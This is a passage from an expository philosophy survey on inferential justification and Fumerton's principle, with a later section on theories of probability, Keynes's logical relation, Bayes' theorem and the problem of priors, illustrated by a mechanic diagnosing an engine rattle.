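The obvious candidate is a belief. Clara believes that the four facts support the caption, and clause 2 of Fumerton's principle concerns this sort of belief.

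Valaris argues that the missing state must at least be open to criticism, as beliefs are. He imagines a man, Tom, who believes that certain spots on the face are the mark of a demon and that people with the mark soon die. Tom sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a symptom of advanced disease, so they are evidence that Bob will soon die. Tom's belief still seems unjustified, and Valaris thinks this is because Tom is not justified in taking the spots to be evidence. If so, the missing state cannot be a mere impression that the conclusion follows, because impressions are neither justified nor unjustified.

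This example has the same weakness as the line on the palm, since Tom relies on an unstated premise about demons that he has no reason to believe. A better example for Valaris would be someone who has all the premises he needs, but whose impression of what follows from them comes from prejudice or wishful thinking.

Matthew Boyle, in a commentary on Valaris, presents a dilemma for anyone who identifies taking with believing. If Clara's belief that the premises support the conclusion is a further premise, she is in Achilles' position. If it isn't, its contribution is unclear, because supplying premises is the only well-understood way one belief rationally produces another. Boyle adds that an extra belief may not even distinguish Clara from Hugo. If the four facts can put the caption into Hugo's head without his seeing why it is true, presumably the four facts and a belief about support could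 do the same.

Valaris replies to the first part of the dilemma by proposing that to believe something is to rule out the possibilities in which it is false. So to believe that a conclusion follows is to rule out every possibility in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Someone who believes this and also believes the premises has no possibility left in which the conclusion is false, so she already believes the conclusion. She needs no extra step, and so no extra premise. The theory fits Clara, who considered the two possibilities for Linda and found that the caption was true in both.

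Boyle objects that a person can rule out a combination of three things without thinking that two of them exclude the third. He also doubts that an ability to see what a proposition rules out can explain insight into what follows, because that ability seems to involve the same insight. Clara, for example, had to see that if Linda is unmarried, the caption is true of Paul. This is itself a small inference, and the account was supposed to explain inferences. Boyle suggests instead that taking a conclusion to follow is a way of having the thoughts one already has, with comprehension, rather than a further thought. He admits that this identifies the phenomenon without clarifying it.

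It also seems that Hugo could acquire the belief without seeing, as Clara does, how the conclusion follows. Suppose a logic teacher tells him that the argument is valid. He is now justified in believing the premises and that they support the conclusion, so he meets both clauses of Fumerton's principle. He can also reasonably believe the caption, yet he still doesn't see how it follows. So either clause 2 does not describe what Clara has, or only some ways of being justified in believing that the premises support the conclusion are enough. Fumerton's suggestion that awareness of the link could replace the belief about it has an advantage here, because a teacher's word does not make Hugo aware of the link.

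### When a conclusion seems to follow

Huemer, who rejects clause 2, has his own account of what Clara has. A *seeming* is an experience in which something appears to be true, as when a stick in water seems bent to someone who knows that it is straight. Huemer argues that there are also inferential seemings, in which one thing appears true, or probably true, in the light of another. According to Moretti, he holds that a person's belief in P is inferentially justified when

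- she has a justified belief in some E,
- it seems to her that, in the light of E, P is true or probably true,
- her justification for E does not depend on her having justification for P,
- she has no sufficiently strong reason against P, and
- her belief in E causes her belief in P by way of the seeming, and in the normal manner.

The second condition replaces clause 2. A seeming needs no justification of its own, so it avoids the regress, as Fumerton's awareness does. Unlike that awareness, it can be mistaken, so Huemer can count the mathematician with the flawed proof as justified. Huemer says that when people rely on background knowledge, as the owner of the burgled house does, that knowledge shapes how things seem to them without having to come to mind.

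Moretti argues that this theory offers less protection against scepticism than it appears to. Suppose Clara asks herself why the caption seems to her to follow. Perhaps she has grasped that it does, but perhaps she is very tired, is developing a mental disorder, or is the victim of a demon that interferes with her reasoning. Moretti thinks that once she has these explanations in mind, she cannot rationally prefer the first unless she has independent reason to reject the others. If she has no such reason, she loses her justification, and if she has one, her justification now depends on it as well as on the premises and the seeming.

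Clara can deal with tiredness by sleeping and then going through the argument again. She cannot test for the demon, because it could have produced any seeming she might use as evidence against it. So she cannot rely on her seemings having usually been right, since she would be judging that record by further seemings. A follower of Huemer might say that the mere possibility of a demon does not undermine her justification unless there is some evidence of one. Moretti replies that choosing one explanation over the rest without a reason would be arbitrary. He suggests that Huemer's theory needs to be supplemented with Crispin Wright's idea of *entitlement*, a default right of every rational person to reject sceptical hypotheses without evidence. Some critics doubt that such a right is a reason to think the hypotheses are false.

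Moretti grants that the difficulty does not affect most people's inferences, since they rarely reflect on how a conclusion seems to them. It is also hard to see why the difficulty should count against seemings in particular. If Clara instead believed that the premises support the conclusion, she could ask what had caused that belief. Even if she were acquainted with the link between them, she could ask whether she really was or only thought so.

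### Why seeing it moves her to the conclusion

Chudnoff thinks that Huemer has described the wrong experience. His examples come from counting. Suppose we want to know how many ways there are to choose 3 people from 10. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose them in order. This counts each group of three 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 times, so there are 720 ÷ 6 = 120 groups. In general, the number of ways to choose r things from n is

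n! / ((n − r)! r!)

where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n.

There are also 120 ways to choose 7 people from 10. We can get this from the formula, since swapping 3 and 7 leaves the bottom line unchanged. Or we can notice that whenever we choose 3 people to come, we choose 7 to stay behind. In the second case the result itself strikes us as true. In the first, it may strike us only that it follows from the formula. Chudnoff holds that Clara's kind of insight resembles the first case, and has four features:

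- When she draws the conclusion because she sees that it follows, her belief rests on the premises alone.
- Seeing that it follows gives her some justification for believing that it follows.
- The conclusion may still not seem true to her in its own right.
- She may see that it follows, and accept the premises, without drawing the conclusion, perhaps because somebody calls her name.

He uses these features to test the other accounts. If Clara's state were just an impression that the conclusion follows, the natural response would be to believe *that it follows*. To reach the conclusion itself, she would have to add this belief to her premises, contrary to the first feature. If instead her state were one in which the conclusion seemed true to her because she accepted the premises, it would give her a reason to believe the conclusion on its own merits, contrary to the third. It would also be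 unclear why this state justified her in thinking that the conclusion follows from the premises, as the second feature requires.

Chudnoff answers by comparing her impression to the remark of a visitor in a cold office who says, "I am freezing." The visitor describes how he feels and thereby asks his host to turn down the air conditioning. Similarly, Clara has an intuition that the premises support the conclusion, and in the right circumstances the same intuition also directs her to infer the conclusion from those premises. If she does so, her belief rests on the premises alone.

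It is hard to explain how an intuition can direct anyone to do anything. The host works out that the visitor wants the air conditioning turned down, but if Clara had to work out what her intuition directs her to do, she would need another inference. Chudnoff agrees that none of the usual explanations of indirect requests applies here. He suggests that the intuition directs her because of her other thoughts, such as her acceptance of the premises and her interest in the conclusion. An equilateral triangle can seem to point in any of three directions, but in a row of similar triangles it seems to point along the row. The comparison is attractive, but it describes what we want to explain. Someone who doubts that an impression of support can rationally move a person to a conclusion will have the same doubt about an impression that also points to the conclusion.

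Even so, Chudnoff's account helps Fumerton in one way. Clause 2 requires a person only to be *justified* in believing that her premises make her conclusion probable, not to believe it. If seeing that the conclusion follows gives her that justification, Clara meets clause 2 without thinking about support. Chudnoff also allows that people make some inferences on autopilot, without the experience of seeing that the conclusion follows. He thinks Fumerton's and Boghossian's principles might then hold only for inferences that involve it. He values these inferences because the person making them is conscious of what she is doing.

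### Awareness that needs no justification

In 2012, Tucker defended a weaker requirement than clause 2. He agrees with Fumerton that an argument justifies its conclusion only for someone who is aware that the premises support it. But on his view, as Graf sets it out, this awareness may be a belief (justified or not), a seeming, or acquaintance, and it need not come from a reliable faculty.

If a person's awareness that a conclusion follows is unjustified and unreliable, it does not make the conclusion more likely to be true, and so it may seem to do nothing to justify it. Michael Bergmann, an American epistemologist, pressed this objection against similar requirements. Tucker denies that justification involves only making a belief likely to be true. He thinks a person's belief must also be connected in her mind with what supports it. He points out that most philosophers already accept something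 like this, since they hold that a person must base her conclusion on her evidence, even though doing so does not make it any more likely to be true.

This is a good answer to the claim that the awareness is irrelevant, but Graf considers it only a partial one. A person can follow terrible rules of reasoning, think that they are good ones, and happen to reach a correct conclusion. If Hugo guesses correctly that the caption follows, and believes the caption because of his guess, he seems to have the awareness that Tucker requires, but he is hardly better off than he was before he guessed. Tucker is stating only a necessary condition, so he need not say that Hugo is justified. But then something other than this undemanding awareness must distinguish Hugo from Clara.

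Graf thinks any such requirement must avoid three faults: excluding children and animals, adding nothing to the justification, and starting a regress. He argues that only a requirement about evidence can avoid all three. On his proposal, a justified person has sufficient evidence that her total evidence on balance supports her belief, and she bases her belief partly on this. The proposal handles the guess, because a guess is not evidence. But the teacher's word is evidence that the premises support the caption, so the proposal may explain why Hugo is justified after talking to the teacher without explaining what Clara can see and he can't.

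### A feeling that the step is reliable

In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea looks for something between a belief about an inference and a bare habit of making it. Boghossian suggests that the belief is tacit, and that a person can state it if challenged. Shea objects that a tacit belief does not explain why following an argument feels different from being carried along by it, and he doubts that most people could state the belief. He proposes that the difference is a feeling of reliability, which is strong when a familiar step goes smoothly and weak when something seems wrong. A person can have this feeling without the concepts of reliability or support.

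His evidence comes from experiments on how people monitor their own thinking. In a typical study, people see a cloud of moving dots, judge whether most of them are moving left or right, and then say how confident they are. On the whole, people are more confident when they are right. Their confidence affects whether they will pay for more information and how they bet on their answer. Interfering with the brain mechanisms involved changes the confidence they report. Similarly, in memory studies, people often have a feeling of knowing a fact before they can recall it, and this feeling predicts whether they will recall it. Young children and some animals also appear to monitor what they remember.

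The studies closest to inference give people a set of premises and ask which conclusion follows. Experimenters measure how right the answer feels by asking for a rating, measuring skin conductance, or seeing whether people reconsider when given the chance. In one well-known problem, which doesn't require formal logic, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked the price of the ball. Most people think first of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. In problems like this one, the more a person's first answer feels right, the less further thinking she does. People also appear to register a conflict when their first answer breaks a rule of logic, and they tend to be more confident in a conclusion when the inference is valid.

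These results show that feelings guide reasoning, but they concern the *conclusion*, while Shea's proposal concerns the *step*. He acknowledges this and extends the findings by analogy. He also points to a difference that most readers can feel. Given the rule "If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom", it is easy to infer "red at the bottom" from "green at the top", but harder to infer "not green at the top" from "not red at the bottom", though both inferences are valid. People are usually less confident about the second kind, and practice in logic makes it more fluent.

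Shea thinks experience trains the feeling. A pattern of inference stops feeling reliable if it leads to contradictions, failed plans or puzzled looks from other people. The regress doesn't arise, because the feeling only needs to be roughly accurate, and nobody has to check it. He judges from studies of other such feelings that they track the truth "not very well, but well enough to be useful". On this account, the boy in the burgled house could have some sense that his conclusion was a good one.

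The feeling is less plausible as an account of what Clara sees, because it is the same for every inference that feels reliable and does not depend on understanding. If Hugo practised on a book of puzzles about people looking at one another, he might learn to answer "yes" at once and feel sure, still without seeing why. On Shea's account, the premises trigger both the feeling and a tendency to draw the conclusion, and the feeling then strengthens or weakens that tendency. A person therefore does not draw the conclusion *because of* the feeling, so the feeling is not quite the state that Boghossian's Taking Condition describes. Shea does explain how people who never think about their reasoning can still become better at it.

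### Inference without conscious thought

Most inferences in daily life involve nothing like Clara's moment of insight. Shea thinks someone may go straight from "this is a whale" to "this is a mammal" without any general belief that whales are mammals. Fumerton treats nearly every everyday argument as having an unstated premise, but if Shea is right, some people rely on a habit instead. Fumerton can still say the habit gives them no justification unless they *have* justification for the general claim.

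Some philosophers call such habits inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, count automatic transitions between thoughts as inferences if they are suitably guided by rules, whether or not the person takes one thought to support another. Valaris would object that such transitions are not a person's own doing. This dispute is partly about the word "inference", but what matters for foundationalism is whether automatic transitions can justify their conclusions.

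In *Varieties of Inference?*, Malmgren (2018) describes Peggy, whose field assistant calls out a bird's wingspan and the stripe on its crown. Peggy judges at once that it was a "goat-eating nutcracker". In another example, Mae reads that some prisoners were tortured and judges that they were wronged. Suppose that neither woman reflects before judging, and that even afterwards she can say very little about how she reached her judgment or what justifies it. Malmgren thinks that judgments like these are often justified, at least to some degree.

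They look inferential. If Peggy had no reason to believe what her assistant told her, she would have no reason for her judgment about the bird, but the reverse is not true. But on the usual account, inferential justification requires a good argument whose premises the person is already justified in believing, and it is hard to say what Peggy's argument is. Malmgren concludes that philosophers must either revise the requirements for inferential justification or accept that some justified beliefs are neither inferential nor noninferential.

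Fumerton could compare Peggy to the police officer who feels sure that a burglary was staged before she can say why, though the officer eventually identifies her evidence and Peggy may never identify hers. If Peggy has stored beliefs about nutcrackers, she may still be justified in believing all her premises. But clause 2 also requires her to be justified in believing that they make her conclusion probable, and nothing in the example suggests that she is. Fumerton could say that her justification, like the boy's, falls short of the ideal. That would be a large concession if much of what experts believe is like this birdwatcher's belief.

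### Competence and evidence

Peggy's skill seems to matter as well as her evidence. In *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, Kearl (2023) argues against what he calls inferential evidentialism, the view that evidence alone determines which inferences a person is justified in making. He argues that her competence also helps to determine this, and that we cannot treat competence as just more evidence.

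He begins with a case that his opponents can explain. Ed, an expert on birds, and Neil, a beginner, hear a song that sounds to both of them like a predator's. Neil infers that it is a predator, while Ed infers only that it is a predator or a mimic. Both are reasonable. An evidentialist can say that Ed has more evidence, because he knows that mimics can sound like this. In effect, Ed's competence consists in having evidence that links the song to the right range of conclusions.

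Kearl doubts that all competence is like this. People acquire skills like Ed's by using more basic ones, such as generalising from a sample, and they do not learn the basic ones by reasoning. He imagines three people who each know that an urn holds 100 balls and watch 99 of them come out black. Call this evidence O, and the claim that the last ball is black B. All three come to believe B.

- Larry reflects, and justifiably believes that O makes B probable.
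- Moe's most trusted colleagues give him strong but misleading evidence that O does *not* make B probable. He believes them, but he comes to believe B anyway.
- Curly, like Larry, believes that O makes B probable. But his trusted colleagues persuade him that O *together with that claim* does not make B probable.

On Fumerton's principle, Larry is justified and Moe isn't. Kearl grants that Moe falls short of ideal rationality, but thinks it wrong to call him incompetent or to say that his inference has nothing in its favour. He compares Moe to Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to hand his friend Jim over to the slave catchers but cannot bring himself to do it. Many people think that Huck deserves some moral credit, though he acts against his own judgment. Similarly, Moe responds to what is in fact good evidence.

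Curly's case threatens a regress. If misleading evidence about a further link can undermine his competence, then competence seems to require the right evidence about infinitely many links, which nobody has. Evidentialists could avoid this by counting all of a person's mental states as evidence, including her skills. Kearl replies that skills would have no evidential role. Larry's skill at generalising explains why he can use the black balls as evidence, but it does not make B more probable, as another black ball would, and he cannot base a belief on it.

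Kearl's own view, *inferential dogmatism*, is named after the position that perception can justify a belief without any prior reason to trust one's eyes. Kearl extends this to basic inference. A person who has the evidence and knows how to generalise from samples has some justification for believing B, though other evidence may defeat it. If she is also justified in believing that O makes B probable, as Larry is, she has a second justification.

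The argument from Moe is weaker than the one from Curly. People can credit Moe with a good habit and still deny that he is justified, because as he sees it he has no reason to believe B. The comparison with Huck does not settle this, since we can admire Huck without supposing that he has a justification he could recognise. Moe's case is also a stronger objection to requiring a *belief* about support than to requiring awareness of it. If Fumerton requires only awareness that O makes B probable, Moe could meet that requirement even though his colleagues persuade him that he is wrong. His awareness would then give him a reason to believe B, while his colleagues would give him a reason to distrust it.

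Curly's case is much like the Tortoise's challenge, and the best reply is again that a person need not use the link as a premise. But Kearl's account has an advantage in explaining people who reason well and think little about it, like the boy in the burgled house, because it makes their skill part of their justification. Hugo may have the same basic competence as Clara, but only her belief results from using it. Kearl would not say that someone with a fluent habit of expecting the opposite of whatever the sample suggests *knows how* to generalise. Larry counts as knowing how only because 99 black balls really do make it probable that the last one is black.

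## A rattling engine: what makes a conclusion probable

In 2008 the philosopher Alan Rhoda criticised Fumerton's account of inference using the example of a mechanic who hears a rattle in an engine and concludes that a piston rod needs replacing. If the mechanic is right, the rattle makes a worn rod probable, just as Larry's 99 black balls make it probable that the last ball is black. Fumerton and most of his critics agree that there are such facts, but argue about who has to grasp them. They agree much less about what these facts are.

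The answer affects how anyone could meet clause 2. If the fact is about engines, the mechanic has to learn it from engines, but if it is about how one claim bears on another, he might be able to know it by thinking.

### How often rattles go with worn rods

The most familiar account explains probability in terms of frequency. On this view, "the rattle makes a worn rod probable" means that most engines that rattle in this way have worn rods. This fact is contingent, because if the manufacturer had fitted a heat shield that worked loose after a year, most such rattles would have come from heat shields. Nobody can discover the frequency just by thinking about rattles and rods, so the mechanic has to learn it from the cars he has repaired or from other mechanics.

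Clause 2 then applies to what he has learned. Suppose he infers that most engines with this rattle have worn rods from a logbook of 200 such engines, 164 of which had worn rods. By clause 2 he must be justified in believing that the logbook makes his conclusion probable. On the frequency view this is another contingent claim, roughly that what is true of the engines in such logbooks is usually true of other engines too. So if every link is a frequency, nobody can know any link without inference, and the regress about links has no end.

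Hasan has another objection to the frequency view, which does not depend on what the mechanic can know. Suppose that the theorem Huemer's careful mathematician believes is false. It is then false in all circumstances, so the frequency with which it is true is zero, yet her belief is reasonable. A frequency theorist could reply that the relevant frequency is how often theorems checked this carefully are true. But the theorist then has to say which class counts. The mechanic's rattle belongs to the classes of rattles in this model of car, rattles in cars this old, and rattles he has heard on a Tuesday, and the frequency of worn rods may differ between them.

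Some philosophers look beyond actual frequencies to what would usually be true under suitable conditions. Hasan replies that such claims are contingent too. BonJour, now defending foundationalism, proposed counting across all possible worlds, that is, all the ways things could have been. Such a frequency would not depend on how things happen to be, so someone might know it a priori. BonJour thinks that worlds in which induction systematically fails are rare.

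James Beebe objected that there are infinitely many possible worlds, and that a frequency in an infinite collection depends on the order in which we count. In the usual order of the whole numbers, half of the numbers are even. But we could also list four odd numbers, then an even one, then four more odd numbers:

1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 9, 11, 13, 15, 4, ...

Every number still appears in the list exactly once, and the frequency of even numbers is now one in five. Numbers at least have a natural order, but possible worlds do not seem to. Hasan concludes that this proposal does not help unless we can work out the right order a priori.

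### Keynes's relation between propositions

In *A Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes (1921) argues that probability is a logical relation between propositions. If knowing E would justify a rational belief in P to a certain degree, then E makes P probable to that degree. A claim is probable only relative to other propositions, just as a town is three miles away only relative to another place. When people simply call a claim probable, they mean that it is probable given what they know.

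On this view, probability is relative to evidence but not a matter of opinion. Suppose the mechanic takes the engine apart and finds the rod in perfect condition. A worn rod is no longer probable given everything he knows, but it is still probable given only what he knew before. Keynes says it would be absurd to deny this, just as it would be absurd for a traveller who has reached a town to deny that it was three miles away when he set out.

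Keynes treats entailment as the extreme case of making a conclusion probable. If the premises make a conclusion certain, it follows from them, and if they make it very probable, it "very nearly follows". If E entails P, E still entails P whatever further claims are added. But if E only makes P probable, a further claim can destroy the support, as the sister's note did for the woman with the burgled house.

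Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, illustrates that Keynes's relation does not depend on how the world happens to be. Suppose that all the many known cats have been kind to birds in a great variety of circumstances. This supports the conclusion that all cats are kind to birds. The premise is false, and even if it were true the known cats might be unlike the rest, but neither fact changes how strongly the premise supports the conclusion. Similarly, if the claim about the logbook makes the mechanic's conclusion probable, it does so in every possible world, including those in which the conclusion is false.

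The probability relation between evidence and conclusion often has no numerical value. Keynes allows exact values mainly when the evidence leaves several alternatives of the same form, exactly one of which is true, and favours none of them. If someone draws a card at random from a normal pack, the probability of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52. In most other cases, we can say at most that the evidence supports one conclusion better than another, or that it gives a conclusion some support. Keynes also thinks that we cannot define the relation in simpler terms, but that this does little harm because we are so familiar with it.

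Keynes held a view very like clause 2 in 1921. He calls a claim about the world, such as "a rod needs replacing", a *primary* proposition. A claim that some evidence supports it to a certain degree is a *secondary* proposition. To rationally believe a primary proposition with less than certainty, a person must know both the evidence and the secondary proposition. She cannot come to know the secondary proposition by argument, because every argument relies on a secondary proposition of its own. She has to know it directly, through acquaintance with the relation between premise and conclusion.

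Keynes's condition is stricter than Fumerton's because it requires knowledge, not just justified belief. But he allows for people who pass from one claim to another without being able to say what relation they have perceived. He calls this "uncompleted" knowledge, which might describe Peggy well, since she recognised the bird without knowing how. He also admits that some people have more power of logical intuition than others, and that no one may be able to perceive some relations of probability.

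### Darker than, and makes probable

Fumerton uses Keynes's theory to explain how someone might know that E makes P probable without inferring it. According to Danne, Fumerton treats making probable as an *internal relation*, one that must hold if the things it relates exist. He suggests that *darker than* is such a relation. If black and white exist, black is darker than white because of what the two colours are like. By contrast, whether a black car is parked to the left of a white one depends on where the drivers left them, and attending to the two colours would not reveal it.

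Someone who sees black and white side by side needs no further evidence that the black is darker. She is directly aware of both colours and so, it seems, of the relation between them. Fumerton thinks the same might be true of propositions. If a person can hold two propositions in mind, and one makes the other probable just because of what the two propositions are, she might be directly aware that it does. She could then know some links between evidence and conclusion a priori, and the regress about links would stop.

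Russell discussed Keynes's theory at length in 1948 and rejected it, mainly because he could see no connection between this kind of probability and truth. A person could believe only what her evidence made highly probable and still be wrong every time. Fumerton replies that there is a necessary connection, because necessarily, if E is true and makes P probable, P is probably true. But "probably" here has Keynes's sense, so the reply will satisfy only people who already think his relation matters. Russell wanted some assurance that well-supported beliefs are mostly true, and no relation that stays the same in every possible world can guarantee that. Defenders of Keynes can say that a theory of probability shouldn't guarantee it, since reasonable people are sometimes unlucky.

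### The same rattle in two garages

So far the mechanic's evidence has been a rattle, and we can use invented numbers to see how little a rattle supports by itself. Suppose 90% of cars with a worn rod rattle in this way, and 5% of other cars do. One garage looks after 2,000 family cars, of which 5% have worn rods. Another looks after 2,000 old taxis, of which 20% have worn rods.

| | Family cars | Taxis |
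|---|---|---|
| Cars with a worn rod | 100 | 400 |
| Those that rattle (90%) | 90 | 360 |
| Cars without a worn rod | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Those that rattle (5%) | 95 | 80 |
| Rattling cars that have a worn rod | 90 of 185, or 49% | 360 of 440, or 82% |

The rattle is the same in both garages, and so is its connection with worn rods. But the mechanic who works on taxis should be fairly confident that a rod needs replacing, while the one who works on family cars should think it about as likely as not. If only one car in a thousand had a worn rod, fewer than 2% of rattling cars would have one. The rattle alone therefore does not determine whether a worn rod is probable.

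The figures of 5% and 20% are *prior probabilities*, which tell the mechanic how likely a worn rod is before he hears the rattle. The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability theory that combines a prior probability with new evidence. For the family cars it gives

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

The numerator is the probability that a car has a worn rod and rattles, and the denominator is the probability that it rattles at all.

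### Huemer's argument from prior probabilities

Huemer uses Bayes' theorem to argue that no empirical reasoning relies on observation alone. In terms of the mechanic, his argument runs as follows.

1. The rattle can justify belief in a worn rod only if a worn rod is probable given the rattle.
2. Whether it is probable depends on how probable a worn rod was to begin with, and on how probable the rattle is with a worn rod and without one.
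3. So the mechanic needs some justification for rejecting combinations of these probabilities on which a worn rod comes out improbable.
4. His observations do not entail that those combinations are wrong, and if he infers that they are wrong from further observations, that inference depends on prior probabilities too.
5. He cannot have an infinite series of empirical reasons.
6. So, if he is justified, some of his justification is a priori.

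The obvious objection is that the mechanic knows from experience how many of his cars have worn rods. Huemer agrees that people often support their priors in this way. In 2011, for example, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments on precognition, eight of which gave statistically significant results. In one, people did better than chance at guessing which of two curtains would have an erotic picture behind it, although a computer chose the location only after they had guessed. Huemer still thinks the results were due to chance, because he found precognition extremely improbable beforehand. He could defend that prior by pointing to earlier claims of psychic powers that turned out to be hoaxes. But he also needs priors to learn anything from those cases.

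The mechanic expects the next rattling engines to be like the 200 in his logbook. Someone else might expect the patterns that have held until today to reverse tomorrow. Both expectations fit the logbook equally well, so the logbook can't make one more reasonable than the other. Huemer makes the same point with an example from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a shamrock *grue* if it has been observed before now and is green, or if it has not been observed before now and is blue. Every shamrock observed so far has been both green and grue. We expect the next one to be green, but no past observation favours this over expecting it to be grue.

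An empiricist might try to avoid priors by adopting a rule that refers only to observations. Under the "straight rule", if 2 out of 3 observed cars had worn rods, the probability that the next one will is 2/3. Huemer shows that this rule is inconsistent. Suppose that the first and third cars had worn rods and the second didn't, and we want to know the probability that the next two will both have them.

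- The probability for the fourth car is 2/3. If it does have a worn rod, the record will be 3 out of 4, so the probability for the fifth is 3/4. The probability for both is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.
- The first three cars form three pairs, and both cars have worn rods in only one of these pairs. So the probability that the next pair will both have them is 1/3.

Huemer has a general argument against all such rules, including any better one someone may find. A rule that agrees with no set of priors breaks the laws of probability. Any other rule agrees with some sets and disagrees with others, and we still need a reason to reject the ones it disagrees with.

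Huemer's argument resembles Russell's case for principles of inference. An empiricist could answer Russell as Huemer answers Fumerton, by denying that a person has to be justified in believing the rules she reasons by. Huemer says this reply doesn't affect his own argument, because the probabilities he has in mind are those of ordinary claims, such as "the next car will have a worn rod", and not of claims about rules or about what supports what. The mechanic only needs to have justification available that would be enough to reject the unsuitable priors. He doesn't need to have any beliefs about probability or be able to give a number.

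So Huemer can accept that empirical inference has an a priori element and still reject clause 2. His argument supports Fumerton's view that observation does not explain how our evidence supports our conclusions, but it gives no reason to think that the mechanic must be aware of that support.

### Where the priors come from

Someone could accept the first two steps of Huemer's argument but deny that priors need any justification. Some philosophers think that probabilities are just people's degrees of belief, and that any degrees of belief are acceptable if they satisfy a few rules of consistency. On this view, the mechanic starts with whatever priors he has and revises them using Bayes' theorem. But then someone with peculiar enough priors could look at the same logbook, conclude that the next rattle will be a sign of low tyre pressure, and be no less reasonable than the mechanic. Most foundationalists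 will find this hard to accept, because they want to know what the evidence supports, not only what follows from a person's initial opinions.

For Keynes, a prior probability must also be relative to something. The mechanic's prior of 5% is relative to what he knows about family cars. Without anything learned from experience, we are left with the probability of a claim relative to truths of logic. Peden explains that theories like Keynes's then face what he calls the Problem of the Priors. Suppose we know nothing about ten cars, and so give each an even chance of having a worn rod, whatever the others are like. The probability that none of them has one is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. It is strange that we could be almost certain, from logic alone, that at least one of the ten has a worn rod.

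Keynes can avoid this result by refusing to give each car a numerical probability, but then he may have nothing definite to put into Bayes' theorem. Peden looks at several later philosophers who adopted Keynes's view of probability but disagreed with him about priors, and thinks none of them obviously improved on him.

### Rhoda's objection

The two garages also show why Rhoda thinks Fumerton's account is psychologically implausible. As Danne reports it, Rhoda's objection is that something else could have caused the sound, so the relation between the rattle and the worn rod is contingent and cannot be an internal relation. There may be a related necessary relation, but its first term is the rattle together with all the mechanic's background beliefs about what is inside an engine, how a healthy engine sounds and what different faults sound like. No mechanic can hold all of this in mind at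 once and see that it makes a worn rod probable.

This is a good objection. Someone could answer, following Hasan, that people must also be able to see *some* relations that don't depend on background information. But anyone who gives this answer concedes Rhoda's point about the mechanic, who doesn't seem aware of any relation that covers all his evidence.

Rhoda suggests weakening the principle. On his version, people see simple, contingent links against a background of beliefs they already hold, and the principle does not require them to justify that background. This probably describes the mechanic better than Fumerton's account does, but it leaves open the most important question for a foundationalist, which is how a link can be justified if the background beliefs it depends on are not.

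### Danne's reply from the psychology of categories

Danne tries to save the simple relation between the rattle and the worn rod. He suggests that the mechanic's background beliefs cause him to hear the noise as a certain *kind* of rattle before he is aware of his evidence, much as a doctor notices a patient's neurosis where a relative hears only odd remarks. On this view, the mechanic no longer needs those beliefs when he considers what the rattle supports, and has to think only about the rattle and the worn rod.

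Danne's evidence is the *causal status effect*, the tendency to categorize things by the features that cause their other features. In an experiment that Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues published in 2000, undergraduates learned about an imaginary bird, the rooban, which typically eats fruit, has sticky feet and climbs trees. The experimenters told them that eating fruit tends to make roobans' feet sticky, because sugar comes out through pores under the feet, and that sticky feet tend to help them climb. The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how well birds lacking one of these features belonged to the category. They gave the lowest ratings to a bird that did not eat fruit, higher ratings to one without sticky feet, and the highest to one that did not climb trees, so a feature mattered more the nearer it was to the start of the causal chain.

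Danne also cites older studies of memory and action. In one, people were faster to recognise that an action belonged to the routine of changing a flat tyre when it was central, such as raising the car, than when it was minor, such as putting away the jack. He infers that a person's belief that the car is up may bring the thought "someone is changing a flat" to mind without her consciously considering that belief. She might then see directly that this thought makes it probable that someone is sweating.

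He admits that the evidence has gaps. The causal status effect can disappear when experimenters say that one feature "always" causes another rather than "tends to" cause it, and it can reverse when a feature has several causes. The studies of routines did not measure the effect. He thinks he can show that Rhoda was too quick without settled psychology, and this is a fair point, though a limited one. People plainly recognise things as belonging to kinds without going through everything they know about those kinds.

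But the rooban experiment is about how people classify a bird. It gives no evidence that the mechanic is aware of a relation between the kind of rattle and the worn rod, or that this relation doesn't depend on his background beliefs, and Danne needs both claims.

The second is doubtful whatever the psychology. Suppose the two mechanics, one with family cars and one with taxis, classify the sound in the same way. They should still reach different conclusions, since a worn rod is 49% likely for one and 82% for the other. What they know about their cars is still relevant after they have classified the sound. Danne allows that mechanics with different backgrounds will perceive different values of the relation between the rattle and the worn rod. But if the relation is internal, it holds because of what the two propositions are and can have only one value, just as the degree to which black is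 darker than white cannot differ between a painter and a plumber. If the two mechanics' evidence differs because each has in effect added his own background to it, then we are back to the complicated relation.

Danne might say that the mechanic's evidence is "a rattle of the kind that worn rods make in cars like these". This makes a worn rod probable, or at least does so more plausibly than "there is a rattle". But the mechanic hardly just hears that the rattle is of this kind, so we need to know what justifies him in believing it. Danne says that his awareness of the evidence is its own justification, and that his background beliefs only cause it. On that account, a palm reader so practised that she immediately sees the crease in Fred's hand as a warning of early death would be just as justified as the mechanic. Both have background beliefs that operate below consciousness, but only the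 mechanic's are justified, so the justification of background beliefs matters even when nobody is thinking about them.

Keynes offers a different way to answer Rhoda. He says that logic can arrange a piece of reasoning so that the relations a person has to perceive directly are explicit and simple. The mechanic could work through the table above one line at a time, seeing only a small step at each line, and so have a justification he could grasp. But very few mechanics have done this, so Keynes's answer helps Fumerton mainly as an account of ideal justification.

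### Ramsey's objection

The dispute between Rhoda and Danne assumes that people can perceive simple enough relations of probability. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, denied this in a review of Keynes's book (Ramsey 1922). Keynes thought that a probability relation holds between any two self-consistent propositions, and Ramsey considers "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". He argues that the probability cannot be 1/2, because if knowing about Napoleon makes it 1/2 probable that the carpet is blue, it presumably makes it 1/2 probable that the carpet is red, and 1/2 probable that it is green, and these cannot all be right. Keynes would say that the probability has no number, but Ramsey thinks there is no probability, because two propositions must be connected in some way before such a logical relation can hold between them.

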